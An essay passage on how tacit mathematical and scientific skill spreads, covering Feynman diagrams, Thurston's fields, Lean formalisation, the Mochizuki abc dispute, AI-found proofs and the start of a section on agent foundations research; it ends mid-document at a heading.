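Freeman Dyson, who had trained as a mathematician in England, supplied the rules. He had talked with Feynman at Cornell during the spring of 1948 and on a drive across the country that summer, then spent time with Schwinger at a summer school in Michigan. According to Kaiser, nobody else had talked at such length with both. Dyson proved that their methods and a third, by the Japanese physicist Tomonaga Sin-itiro, were mathematically equivalent. In two papers published in 1949, he explained step by step how to draw the diagrams and translate them into formulas. He also derived the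 rules from first principles, which Feynman had not attempted, and showed how to remove the infinities from any calculation. The papers came out months before Feynman's own, and for years physicists cited them more often.

In the autumn of 1948 Dyson had also moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its new director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was turning it into a place where young theorists spent two years after their doctorates. A new building was late, so Dyson and eleven other junior theorists shared one office for much of the autumn. Dyson taught the others to use the diagrams and organised joint calculations. The postdocs then took teaching jobs around the country and trained students of their own.

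Kaiser counts 114 authors who used Feynman diagrams between 1949 and 1954 in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. The Princeton postdocs, or students and colleagues they had trained in their new jobs, submitted more than four-fifths of the articles. All but two of the remaining authors had dealt directly with Feynman. Although Schwinger later said dismissively that the diagrams had "brought computation to the masses", physicists still needed personal instruction to use them.

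Departments with no link to the Princeton network of postdocs did not use Feynman diagrams, even years after Dyson published his instructions. Fritz Rohrlich, one of Dyson's first converts, advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody from the network was there to help.

All this resembles what Collins found among the builders of the TEA laser. Kaiser, Ito and Hall draw the same parallel in *Spreading the tools of theory*, arguing that historians should understand the transfer of skill in theoretical sciences in the same terms as in experimental ones.

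### What did the tutors supply?

The figures cover only people who used the diagrams. To learn whether contact was necessary, one would also want to know how many people tried to learn from Dyson's papers alone and gave up. The unconnected departments are the right sort of comparison, but perhaps nobody there tried. Rohrlich's advice was a prediction by somebody who knew the method well, and the student may never have tested it. The figures also omit any solitary reader who mastered the rules but published nothing with them. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2016), who used Kaiser's data in *The power of a good idea*, concede that counting only published authors as adopters underestimates adoption.

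The authors' ages suggest that motive mattered. More than 80 per cent were still graduate students or postdocs when they began to use the diagrams, and most of the others were less than seven years past their doctorates. Older physicists could read the same papers, and many had young colleagues nearby who could have taught them, but most didn't try to learn. Established theorists had other methods that worked and less to gain from a new one. Because the record doesn't distinguish people who never tried a method from those who tried and failed, lack of motive is a fifth possible explanation, alongside the four explanations of failure.

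Letters from the early 1950s give some direct evidence that physicists could lack the skill to use Feynman diagrams. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdocs exchanged increasingly detailed letters because they kept getting different answers to what was supposed to be the same calculation. As late as 1953, Leonard Schiff, Stanford's senior theorist, thought it worth mentioning in a letter of recommendation that a student understood the diagrams.

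But discrepant answers may also come from the length of the calculations. Two of the Princeton postdocs, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, calculated how strongly an electron responds to a magnetic field. They had the best apprenticeship available, since Dyson had got them started in person, but they still made a series of algebraic errors. Comparison with experiment did not reveal the errors, because their result, 1.001147 in units where the simplest approximation gives 1, agreed extremely well with the latest measurements. Other physicists found the errors eight years later, and correcting them changed the fifth decimal place.

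Most of what the tutors taught about drawing and translating diagrams was later written down. By the mid-1950s, textbooks had tables that listed each part of a diagram beside its mathematical factor. Kaiser (2020), in *Teaching Feynman's Tools*, calls the diagrams routine today and notes that computers can draw them. That part of the skill therefore looks like Collins's relational kind, which stays unwritten only until someone makes the effort to write it down. Yet contact remained the main route for years after Dyson published explicit rules in 1949. Rules that are enough for a computer may still leave a student needing worked examples, someone to check an answer, and a reason to think the effort worthwhile, all of which the Princeton office supplied together.

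It also supplied habits whose value nobody could yet check. Fewer than a fifth of the articles used the diagrams for the long electrodynamic calculations that Dyson's rules were meant for. More than half dealt with nuclear particles, whose interactions are strong. There, the number that takes the place of 1/137 lay somewhere between 7 and 57. If it is 10, each further exchange makes a term about ten times *larger*, so a physicist can't ignore the later drawings. "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" Feynman told Enrico Fermi in 1951. (Mesons were among the new nuclear particles.)

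Young theorists used the diagrams anyway, as pictures of collisions or as a way of sorting particles. Students at Cornell came to draw diagrams like those of their teachers and unlike those at Columbia or Rochester. Until physicists found a rule-bound way to calculate the strong force in 1973, students of different teachers learned different methods and had no agreed test of which was right. One would expect this in a field with no settled content to pass on, so the fact that these habits passed from person to person is not evidence that they were skills.

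In *Tools without Theories*, a review of Kaiser's book, the philosopher Chris Smeenk asks whether the results came from the diagrams themselves or from the mathematics behind them. He thinks the real innovation in some of the later applications was a technique from complex analysis. If so, counting drawings may capture the most visible part of what students learned but miss the most important part. Smeenk suggests asking whether different practitioners reliably reach the same conclusions from the diagrams. This is a good test of skill because it measures what people can do with a method, not how often they use it.

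### Moscow before the visitors came

The Soviet Union comes closer to an experiment, because the Cold War cut its physicists off from the Americans while American journals still reached Moscow. Kaiser reports that Soviet physicists did not take up the diagrams at anything near the usual pace until the mid-1950s, when face-to-face workshops resumed under the "Atoms for Peace" initiatives.

Some of them had already learned the method from written papers. In *Landau's Theoretical Minimum, Landau's Seminar, ITEP in the Beginning of the 1950's*, Boris Ioffe recalls starting work in January 1950 at the Moscow institute now called ITEP. He neglected a dull assignment on accelerators to read the new papers by Feynman, Schwinger and Dyson, and translated some of them into Russian. He says nobody in Moscow was proficient in the new methods, but he names three others who learned them. No foreign physicist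 visited the city until 1955. Bettencourt and colleagues begin their count of Soviet authors in 1952, so diagrams were appearing in the main Soviet journal about three years before any foreign visitor could have explained them.

These readers were unusual. Ioffe had spent almost two years passing the "theoretical minimum", a series of examinations set by Lev Landau, the leading Soviet theorist. Few of Landau's textbooks existed yet, so candidates prepared from other books and from research papers in English and German, some about a hundred pages long. Landau would set a problem, leave the room, and come back every fifteen or twenty minutes to look over the candidate's shoulder. By 1948 only about a dozen people had passed. Anyone who had passed was very able and had long practice at turning papers into working knowledge, so talent could explain Ioffe's success as well as good instructions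 could.

Soviet physicists also faced domestic obstacles. Landau distrusted the new work. According to *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012), two speakers who tried to report on Feynman's papers at Landau's seminar were thrown out halfway through. Isaak Pomeranchuk, who ran the theory group at ITEP, then organised a separate seminar on quantum field theory, which began with Dyson's paper. In the spring of 1950 the government put all the institute's theorists to work on a reactor to produce tritium, which it wanted designed within weeks. For many years afterwards Ioffe divided his time between reactors and particle physics.

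Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues attribute the Soviet Union's late start with Feynman diagrams to isolation, but the slow growth afterwards to institutional resistance. They fitted epidemic models to the number of authors using the diagrams in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. In these models, a "susceptible" physicist meets a user of the diagrams, incubates the idea for a while and becomes a user too. The fits give estimates of how fast the idea spread, but they can't be used to test whether it needed contact to spread, because the models assume that it did.

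The diagrams spread especially fast in Japan, where physicists had already developed similar methods. Kaiser says that they spread through personal contact there too, but people who already have most of the background need less teaching.

We cannot infer from the Soviet delay how much contact with foreign experts helped, because isolation, a hostile seminar and reactor work may all have slowed adoption of the diagrams at the same time. Such contact was not indispensable, though, since a few exceptional readers learned the diagrams from Dyson's paper and one another.

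### Thurston's two fields

Thurston's case rests mainly on his own recollections. But because he brought new ideas to both fields, differences between teachers cannot explain why one grew and the other shrank.

The first field was the theory of foliations, which Thurston took up as a graduate student. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points, as the surface of the Earth does to somebody standing on it. A foliation divides a manifold into layers, and Thurston compared it to a cloth made of infinitely thin stripes. By the mid-1970s he had proved several dramatic theorems, including one that gives the exact conditions under which a manifold has a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay away from the subject, and people told Thurston, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

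Thurston gives two reasons for the exodus. The first is that he wrote his papers in what he calls a conventional, formidable style. They relied on background that was not yet standard and barely explained conclusions he had reached after long thought. His cryptic remarks, such as that a certain invariant "measures the helical wobble of a foliation", mystified most readers. The second reason was credit. He had supposed that mathematicians wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand things for themselves and to have theorems of their own to prove.

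Thurston denies that foliation theory was exhausted. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019), in *W. P. Thurston and French Mathematics*, give exhaustion more weight. They say that he solved all the major open problems in the subject, whose world centre was then France, and that this eventually led to the disappearance of the foliation group at Orsay, near Paris. But they note that his 1976 paper called for further work, and that Gaël Meigniez has recently returned to his ideas and obtained unexpected results. Probably the famous problems had been solved and few people could see the next ones.

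Thurston had lectured at Orsay in 1972, and several of its young researchers had come to hear him, so lack of contact does not explain what happened there.

Thurston acted differently in his second field, the study of three-dimensional manifolds. He had conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries, and had proved this for a large class known as Haken manifolds. Most topologists knew little of the hyperbolic geometry that the idea depended on, so he concentrated on explaining that background in lectures and in notes for a graduate course. He sent the notes out every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and groups all over the world held seminars on them. A typical reader wrote back that the notes were beautiful, but that their seminar had just spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

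Thurston also wrote papers with substantial parts of the proof, and got almost no response. He concluded that mathematicians had wanted to learn his ways of thinking more than that particular proof. Because he was slow to publish theorems he could already prove, others had room to find proofs and earn credit, and the field thrived.

### Why minutes become an hour and then twenty pages

Thurston's account of how mathematics passes between people starts from the observation that one specialist can often explain the proof of an important new theorem to another in minutes. Presenting the same proof in a talk to specialists takes an hour, and the written version fills fifteen or twenty pages, which they need hours or days to read.

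He attributes this to what people can do face to face. They draw, gesture, make sound effects and, above all, ask questions, so the speaker can spend the time on what the listener does not understand. A lecturer has to guess what that is, and audiences are bad at asking. In papers, writers translate their ideas into symbols and logic, and readers have to translate them back.

Specialists can read papers in their own field quickly. Thurston says that in a familiar field he reads for the thoughts between the lines and skips most of the formal detail, as someone who already understands toasters might skip the manual for a new one. A newcomer has only the formal detail to work from.

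The medium is only part of the explanation. At a workshop at Bowdoin College in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. For other parts, the reverse was true. The speaker, the idea and the setting were the same, so the difference lay in what the listeners already knew. Some steps should have taken two minutes to explain, but nobody present could have grasped them in under an hour. In principle, an author could write out the hour-long explanation for each audience, but the paper would be long.

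The quick explanation is short because it leaves out whatever the listener already knows, which counts against the view that it contains something inexpressible. Thurston does think that something is lost on paper over the years. A group of mathematicians can keep a way of thinking alive among themselves, but newcomers take the written version more literally, and the formalism gradually displaces the ideas behind it.

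### The duty to leave a record

Thurston's essay was a reply to Jaffe and Quinn. In *Theoretical Mathematics*, they had described his theorem on Haken manifolds as a grand insight with "beautiful but insufficient hints" in place of a full proof, and said it had become a roadblock for many investigators.

Jaffe and Quinn's argument is partly about credit. Mathematicians do not reward the same result twice. If somebody announces a theorem and sketches the proof, whoever does the hard work of completing the proof is only "filling in the details". If the theorem had been announced as a conjecture, the same work would count as proving it. People therefore avoid the topic, and nobody can safely build on it. Their older example is Poincaré's founding paper on topology, from 1895, which claimed too much and proved too little. The subject then took fifteen or twenty years to get going. Jaffe and Quinn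 proposed that authors label speculation clearly and leave a major share of the credit to those who supply the proofs.

Thurston and his critics Jaffe and Quinn agree more than their tone suggests, since both sides think that a field dies when one person takes all the credit. But Thurston's history fits poorly with Jaffe and Quinn's argument. By his account, people left foliations after he had published respectable papers on his most important results there, while the study of three-manifolds grew even though he was slower to publish full proofs.

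Jaffe and Quinn granted in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"* that papers are a poor introduction to a subject. They called them "the whetstones which give the final edge to mastery", and a last resort for anyone who has no other way to learn. They thought that informal explanation gives the level of understanding a teacher wants for students, enough to appreciate a result but usually not enough to use or extend it. In their view, Thurston could get by on conversation because he was an exceptionally powerful mathematician, whereas most mathematicians rely on the literature. People who work far from the main centres or come a generation later depend on it most.

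Ioffe in Moscow was such a reader. He could learn the new electrodynamics because Dyson had written it out in full, and a report of Feynman's talk at Pocono would have been of little use to him. Thurston's memories of graduate school at Berkeley also support the complaint. He learned there, mostly by asking people, that experts relied on some facts that might have no written source, and that some published theorems were generally known to be false. All of this could have been published, but it wasn't, so a student elsewhere with the same library would have had no warning.

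Thurston also disagreed with Jaffe and Quinn about Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was then new. Thurston pointed out that experts had quickly come to believe it because of its main ideas, before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn answered in December 1993 that the details were still inconclusive and the result uncertain. The proof did have a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the following year. The experts had been right about the theorem, but nobody had a proof to learn from until the gap was repaired.

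### How far the notes could go alone

A seminar in France gives some idea of what Thurston's readers could work out without him. In 1976 Valentin Poénaru brought a set of Thurston's notes on surfaces to Orsay. They contained definitions, pictures and statements of results, but left the proofs for later. The seminar spent the academic year working out the theory, and Thurston never attended. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos recall that its members got stuck on one problem, how to attach a boundary to Teichmüller space, the space of all the geometries a surface can have. They asked Thurston for help but could reach him only by post, and they did not find a complete answer until 1978, when he came to another session of the seminar in Switzerland.

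On this evidence, a group of good mathematicians could rebuild most of a theory from an outline and needed its author for one hard step. That step was at most weakly tacit, because the seminar published its results as a book in 1979. The outline had left out relational knowledge, which the seminar codified. Students then used the book, along with Thurston's later notes and courses at Orsay, and several of them wrote doctoral theses in the 1980s. One of them, Francis Bonahon, later proved a major conjecture from the notes.

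Talent alone does not explain the growth of the field. Thurston was exceptionally gifted, and few people worked through the harder sections of his notes until much later. But when he accepted a prize in 2012, he said that many people had picked up ways of thinking he once believed were his alone, and had proved theorems he had tried and failed to prove. Other mathematicians could check those proofs, so there is little reason to think these people had merely adopted a local fashion.

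The difference between the two fields may owe less to Thurston's writing than he thought. By the time he finished with foliations, the best-known problems in that field had been solved. In three-manifolds, he left a conjecture that included the Poincaré conjecture, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and Grigory Perelman didn't prove it until 2002. A graduate student choosing between the two fields in 1980 had good reason to prefer three-manifolds, even without reading Thurston's notes.

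## What a complete written proof conveys and what it leaves out

Thurston's readers had to work out the missing steps in his notes themselves. Mathematicians can now write out every step of a proof so that a computer can check it. If writing alone can ever pass on what a mathematician knows, a proof this complete should do it.

### Writing out every step

A formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, it has so many steps that checking it is generally a job for a computer. The most popular language for such proofs among mathematicians is called Lean. Suppose somebody wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even:

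1. Choose a definition. One option is that n is even if there is a whole number k with n = k + k. Another is that n leaves no remainder when divided by 2. People switch between the two without noticing, but in Lean somebody has to prove that they agree.
2. State the theorem: for all whole numbers m and n, if m is even and n is even, then m + n is even.
3. Restore the steps that a textbook would skip. The definition supplies numbers k and l with m = k + k and n = l + l. So m + n = (k + k) + (l + l), which equals (k + l) + (k + l) because the order and grouping of a sum do not matter. The number that the definition asks for is therefore k + l.
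4. Run the checker. A program called the kernel verifies each inference and rejects the proof if any of them fails.

Lean users can leave routine rearrangements to automated tools and cite earlier results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Even so, formalising a serious proof used to take years, and the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems now do most of the work of formalising. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was produced in 11 days and is 13 million lines of Lean. The proof follows a 1995 exposition of the argument by Wiles and Taylor, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising a more modern proof.

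The computer checks the proof, but a person still has to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it. Any mathematician who knows Lean would spot this mistake, but others are harder to spot. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

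### What formalisation brings into the open

Authors who write for specialists leave out conditions they stated earlier, or expect readers to see that two definitions are equivalent. Readers correct misprints without thinking. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that a team based at Tsinghua University had an AI system formalise four theorems of group theory from the original literature. The system had to make every such assumption explicit. It also resolved a conflict between definitions in two classic texts and corrected an oversight that had stood for years.

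This is relational tacit knowledge, like the capacitor's position in Collins's laser study. It could have been written down, but the intended readers did not need it.

A student also has to learn whom to believe. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no researcher can verify every result they use, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. Thurston asked around at Berkeley and learned that some published theorems were false. A student with a library of formally verified proofs would have less need to ask others which results are true.

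But the checker doesn't assess how anyone found the proof. In the example above, Lean confirms that k + l is the number required, whether the author saw this at once or tried a hundred other numbers first. In a long proof, thinking of the right object to try is often the main idea, and a formal version contains the object without the reason for trying it. Authors can explain their reasons in comments, but the computer doesn't check those.

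People can even have a complete proof without fully understanding it. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the leading number theorists, asked for volunteers to formalise a theorem of his. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and still had small doubts about it. Johan Commelin led the team that verified it, with only minor corrections. According to the talk *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, they also simplified the proof "without fully understanding it". They evidently understood each part well enough to improve it, which is more than checking requires. Scholze described Lean as an assistant in finding a way through the "thick jungle" of the proof, so formalising a proof can help understanding as well as certainty.

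### The enormous theorem

The most ambitious test so far concerns the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof mathematicians were afraid of losing. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into *simple* groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

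The list of finite simple groups is short, but proving it complete took about 100 mathematicians roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. They announced the result in 1983 with a gap in the proof that took another 1,221 pages to close in 2004. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* treats the project as a case study in how mathematics depends on trust, consensus, and work passed from one generation to the next.

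By the 2010s, many of the people who had built the proof were old, and few younger mathematicians were learning it. The articles would survive, but they were scattered and written for colleagues who already knew the strategy. The worry was that if someone later found a mistake, nobody would know how to repair it.

The specialists responded by writing more. Four of them produced a 350-page overview, which Scientific American compared to a study guide for the full proof. Two of them, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, also belonged to a group partway through rewriting the whole proof, a project Thomas (2015) described in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*. Evidently they thought much of what they knew could be written down but had not been yet.

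On 26 October 2026 Axiom Math released a complete machine-checked version. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result is 43.1 million lines of Lean. Less than two months earlier, a member of the Tsinghua team had said that a full formalisation was still a very long way off. That team's four theorems, which are part of the same classification, had taken seven months.

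Most of the errors that Axiom found in the published proof were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. Another 34 departures from the published record were more notable. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces the error to a claim in a 1986 proof by Walter that fails for a group called PSL₂(49). This group has only 58,800 elements, which is tiny for the subject, yet the mistake had stood for forty years. Working with Lyons and Solomon, Axiom's team used a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976 to prove a new theorem that avoided the problem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true even though its published proof was wrong.

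The fear was reasonable, because a newcomer who tried to learn this part of the subject from Walter's paper would have got stuck on a step that nobody could justify, and might have blamed their own lack of skill. It also helped that Lyons and Solomon were still there to consult. The ingredients of the repair had been in print for half a century, but nobody can say how long the agents and their supervisors would have taken to find them without their help.

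For the most part, though, the written record was better than its reputation. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, counts 715 papers and books and reports that the formal proof follows the original one. To formalise it, the agents had to restore thousands of pages' worth of omitted steps. They finished in 24 days, which would not have been enough if those steps had depended on something only the authors could convey in person.

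It is less clear that the formal version preserves anyone's understanding of the proof. It has nearly 2,900 lines for every page of the original, and no student will learn group theory by reading them. If every specialist died, mathematicians could keep using the classification with confidence and look up exactly what each part of the proof depends on. But they would still need something like the overview and the rewritten proof to learn why the proof works.

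Even the confidence depends on someone reading the definitions. Axiom's final statement relies on about 5,600 lines of them, including those of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard has not met anybody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that no faulty definition leaves a real simple group off the list, because if one did, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a definition loose enough to let in groups that do not belong would make the theorem easier to prove, so somebody who knows the groups has to rule that out.

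### Mochizuki's proof

Many experts read the classification and believed it. Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture has also been published in full, but few mathematicians outside his circle accept it.

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with r, the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers. Usually r is larger than c, but in 3 + 125 = 128 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is only 30. According to the conjecture, for any exponent greater than 1, c is larger than r raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

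Mochizuki, who works at Kyoto University, released his proof in August 2012 in four papers that introduce what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory. In March 2018 Scholze and another German number theorist, Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix came away convinced that there was no proof.

Scholze and Stix, in *Why abc is still a conjecture*, locate the problem in Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. With most of the details left out, the argument compares a quantity h, which grows with the size of the numbers, with a quantity d, which depends roughly on their primes. The corollary leads to the inequality

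−h ≤ average of (jd − j²h), for j = 1, 2, …, n

For example, if n = 2, the average of j is 1.5 and the average of j² is 2.5. The inequality becomes −h ≤ 1.5d − 2.5h, which simplifies to h ≤ d. So the primes limit the size of the numbers, as the conjecture requires.

The result depends entirely on the squares. Mochizuki's argument involves several copies of the real numbers, and comparing quantities in different copies requires matching their scales. Scholze and Stix argue that if this is done consistently, the factor j² disappears and the inequality becomes −h ≤ 1.5d − h, or 0 ≤ d, which is trivial. On the last day Mochizuki answered that the scales do match, up to some blurring. Scholze and Stix thought this would require so much blurring that the inequality would be useless.

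### "Fundamental misunderstandings"

In *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15*, Mochizuki (2019) replied that his critics had fundamentally misunderstood the theory by treating different objects as the same. He illustrated this with a very simplified model. Let A and B be positive numbers with A = 2B by definition, and suppose a theorem shows that −2B ≤ −2A + 1. Then −A ≤ −2A + 1, so A is at most 1. A critic who insists that A and B are the same number will get A = 2A, and hence A = 0, which contradicts the assumption that A is positive. The contradiction comes from the critic's claim that A = B, and the original argument is still valid.

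The model's logic is sound, but it assumes the theorem on which its conclusion depends. The dispute is about whether Mochizuki has a counterpart to the model's inequality on the right scale.

Mochizuki also said that a week is never long enough, and that substantial progress in understanding the theory takes months of discussions. Fesenko, a number theorist who defends the theory, likewise says that nobody can digest the prerequisites quickly, though some doctoral students who began knowing almost nothing about the area have learned them. Taken at face value, Mochizuki and Fesenko are claiming that the papers alone are not enough and that learners need long contact with people who understand the theory. In their account of the week, however, Scholze and Stix write that Mochizuki agreed they understood the substantial mathematical content well, and that he could not explain why some of their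 simplifications were not allowed.

The two sides have not come closer since. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) points out that his papers have passed peer review at two journals, while his critics' manuscript has not appeared in one. He also complains that they never proved any logical connection between their simplified version and his theory. Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, holding that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete but that his own work supplies a robust version of the theory.

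In April 2026 Mochizuki said he was writing part of the argument in Lean. His slides, *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki 2026), describe the logic as rather simple and present Lean mainly as a way to communicate that simplicity to other mathematicians. He says that skeletal code for the last part of the disputed step already exists, but that filling in enough detail to release it will take more time. This changes the dispute somewhat, because if the logic is simple enough to formalise, the missing knowledge is at most relational, and publishing the code is the way to pass it on.

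### Missing skill or missing argument?

If one side tells a mathematician from another field "you have not understood it" and the other says "there is nothing there to understand", the mathematician cannot tell which side is right by reading the papers. But the two explanations lead to different expectations.

If the critics lacked a skill, competent people who spend enough time with those who have it should come to see the step. Project LANA, at Japan's ZEN University, comes close to testing this. It started work in the autumn of 2023 and aims to verify the theory in Lean. Its members have kept up a dialogue with Mochizuki for much longer than a week. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that, as of July, it was still unclear to many members, at least, how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. In particular, Mochizuki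 treats two calculations as "tautologically equivalent", and they could not find a clear explanation of why. They have suspended judgement, and cannot yet say whether the proof has a real gap or they don't understand it deeply enough.

The physicist and blogger Peter Woit thinks the LANA team has found the gap in Mochizuki's proof. In *Various and Sundry*, Woit (2026) says the gap is where Scholze and Stix said the problem was, and that nobody has an argument for the missing step except that it is obvious. He calls this a non-expert opinion. In a comment on the post, a reader quotes passages from the full LANA report that are more favorable to Mochizuki. The team agrees that the scales in Scholze and Stix's diagram do not match, but doesn't think this defeats the proof, because it reads Mochizuki as making the comparison within a single copy. The argument then depends on a compatibility condition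 that is not obviously false, but that the team has not proved.

Readers who lack background tend to get lost throughout a text, but two groups of experts, eight years apart, followed the theory up to the same corollary and stopped. This is evidence that the proof is missing an argument, but it isn't conclusive. LANA's members knew where Scholze and Stix had stopped, and a single very hard idea could have stopped both groups at the same point.

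Outsiders can also look at what successful learners are able to do. Physicists who learned Feynman's diagrams got answers that others could compare with experiment, and Thurston's readers proved theorems that others could check. Mochizuki says that quite a number of professional mathematicians understand his theory, but to persuade an outsider, one of them would need to explain the disputed step to somebody who did not already accept it. Agreement among people who trained together is weaker evidence, because they may have learned the same mistake from their teacher.

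On the present evidence, the proof is more likely to be missing an argument than to rely on a skill its readers haven't learned. A formal proof would refute this, and nobody would have to spend months in Kyoto to check it. The lack of a formal proof can't fully confirm that an argument is missing, but it is harder to explain away now that AI systems can formalise 15,000 pages in 24 days.

### Proofs found by AI

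AI systems now find proofs as well as check them. In November 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude helped prove the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, which is about how closely the primes follow the regular pattern that Gauss noticed. Leading mathematicians say the proof is correct, according to International Business Times' *Claude May Have Solved A 167-Year Math Mystery* (2026). Written for human readers, it would fill more than 250,000 pages, and even its originator does not yet fully understand it, as Garud (2026) reports in *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben*. Brumfiel (2026) wonders whether anyone ever will in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution to a century-old math problem*.

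Some AI results are easier to follow. Woit mentions in the same post that somebody used an AI agent in the summer of 2026 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that if a certain determinant, built from the derivatives of a polynomial map, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map reverses the first one. A reader can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, since nothing can reverse such a map.

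Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture for decades, with the help of supervisors, seminars and corridor conversations. The models instead learned first to predict a very large body of text. Their developers then had them practise on problems whose answers a program could check, and training reinforced whatever led to correct answers.

A machine has learned to prove theorems without an apprenticeship, which is strong evidence for part of the claim that people can do the same. A learner can evidently get what a mathematician needs to find proofs, or a working substitute for it, from written mathematics and a great deal of corrected practice. Nobody could have been sure of that ten years ago. It would be surprising if something essential could be learned only in person.

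But people have to learn from far less text and practice than the models do, and personal contact may be how they manage it. A good supervisor can save a student months by saying which paper to skip. The models' training also involved human guidance, since mathematicians supplied some of the problems and graded some of the answers.

The other reading is that the skill is as tacit as ever and has only moved from mathematicians to the model. A model's abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can work out a method for finding proofs by reading them. Mathematicians can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but checking it does not teach them how to find the next one. Similarly, Poincaré's colleagues could check his theorem about Fuchsian functions without being able to come up with the idea he had on the omnibus.

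This also seems right, and it is compatible with the first reading, which is about how a learner acquires the skill, not what form it takes afterwards. But tacit skill can spread much faster between models than between people. Collins's laser builders had to visit one another because knowledge that nobody had put into words could spread only through personal contact. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes, and the copy is as good at mathematics as the original.

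As Thornton's objection to Collins implies, none of this means that mathematicians could have written their skill down for one another. The more practical lesson for a human student concerns correction, because the models practised with a program that reliably and immediately checked whether they were right. Without such a check, mistakes still get through. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and by mid-November it had retracted three because of a sign error. Buzzard notes that none of the three came with Lean code.

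People had also already chosen and precisely stated the problems that AI has solved. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, and everybody agreed on what would count as a solution. Models are much less reliable at judging proposals for alignment research, which no program can check. Proving is the part of a theorist's work with the best feedback, so one would expect a learner without a teacher to get furthest there.

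## What judgement agent foundations research requires

Agent foundations is largely mathematics, so a computer could check its proofs as it checked those of group theory. But researchers in the field have a good deal to do before there is anything to prove, because they start from ideas that nobody has defined. The work has roughly five steps:

1. Notice that a familiar idea is confused.
2. List what a good account of it would have to satisfy.
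3. Find a mathematical object that meets these requirements.
4. Prove theorems about the object.
5. Ask whether the object still captures the original idea.

A proof can settle everything in the fourth step. It can also show that an object meets a formally stated requirement, or that two requirements conflict. But researchers have to judge for themselves whether the list of requirements was the right one and whether the object captures what people were confused about, because no proof can show either.

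### Doubts about a known calculation

Logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, went through all five steps. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes two reasons someone might be unsure what a computer running a familiar program will output. The output may depend on a coin toss they did not see, in which case looking at the coin would remove the doubt. Or they may know the input but still need time to think through the answer, for instance if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even.

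Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement. The law therefore requires a reasoner to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. Others later proposed applying the law only after somebody has proved the implication, but this doesn't settle what to believe before the proof. Noticing the confusion must have taken some insight, but anyone can now learn about it from a paragraph.

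### Seventeen requirements

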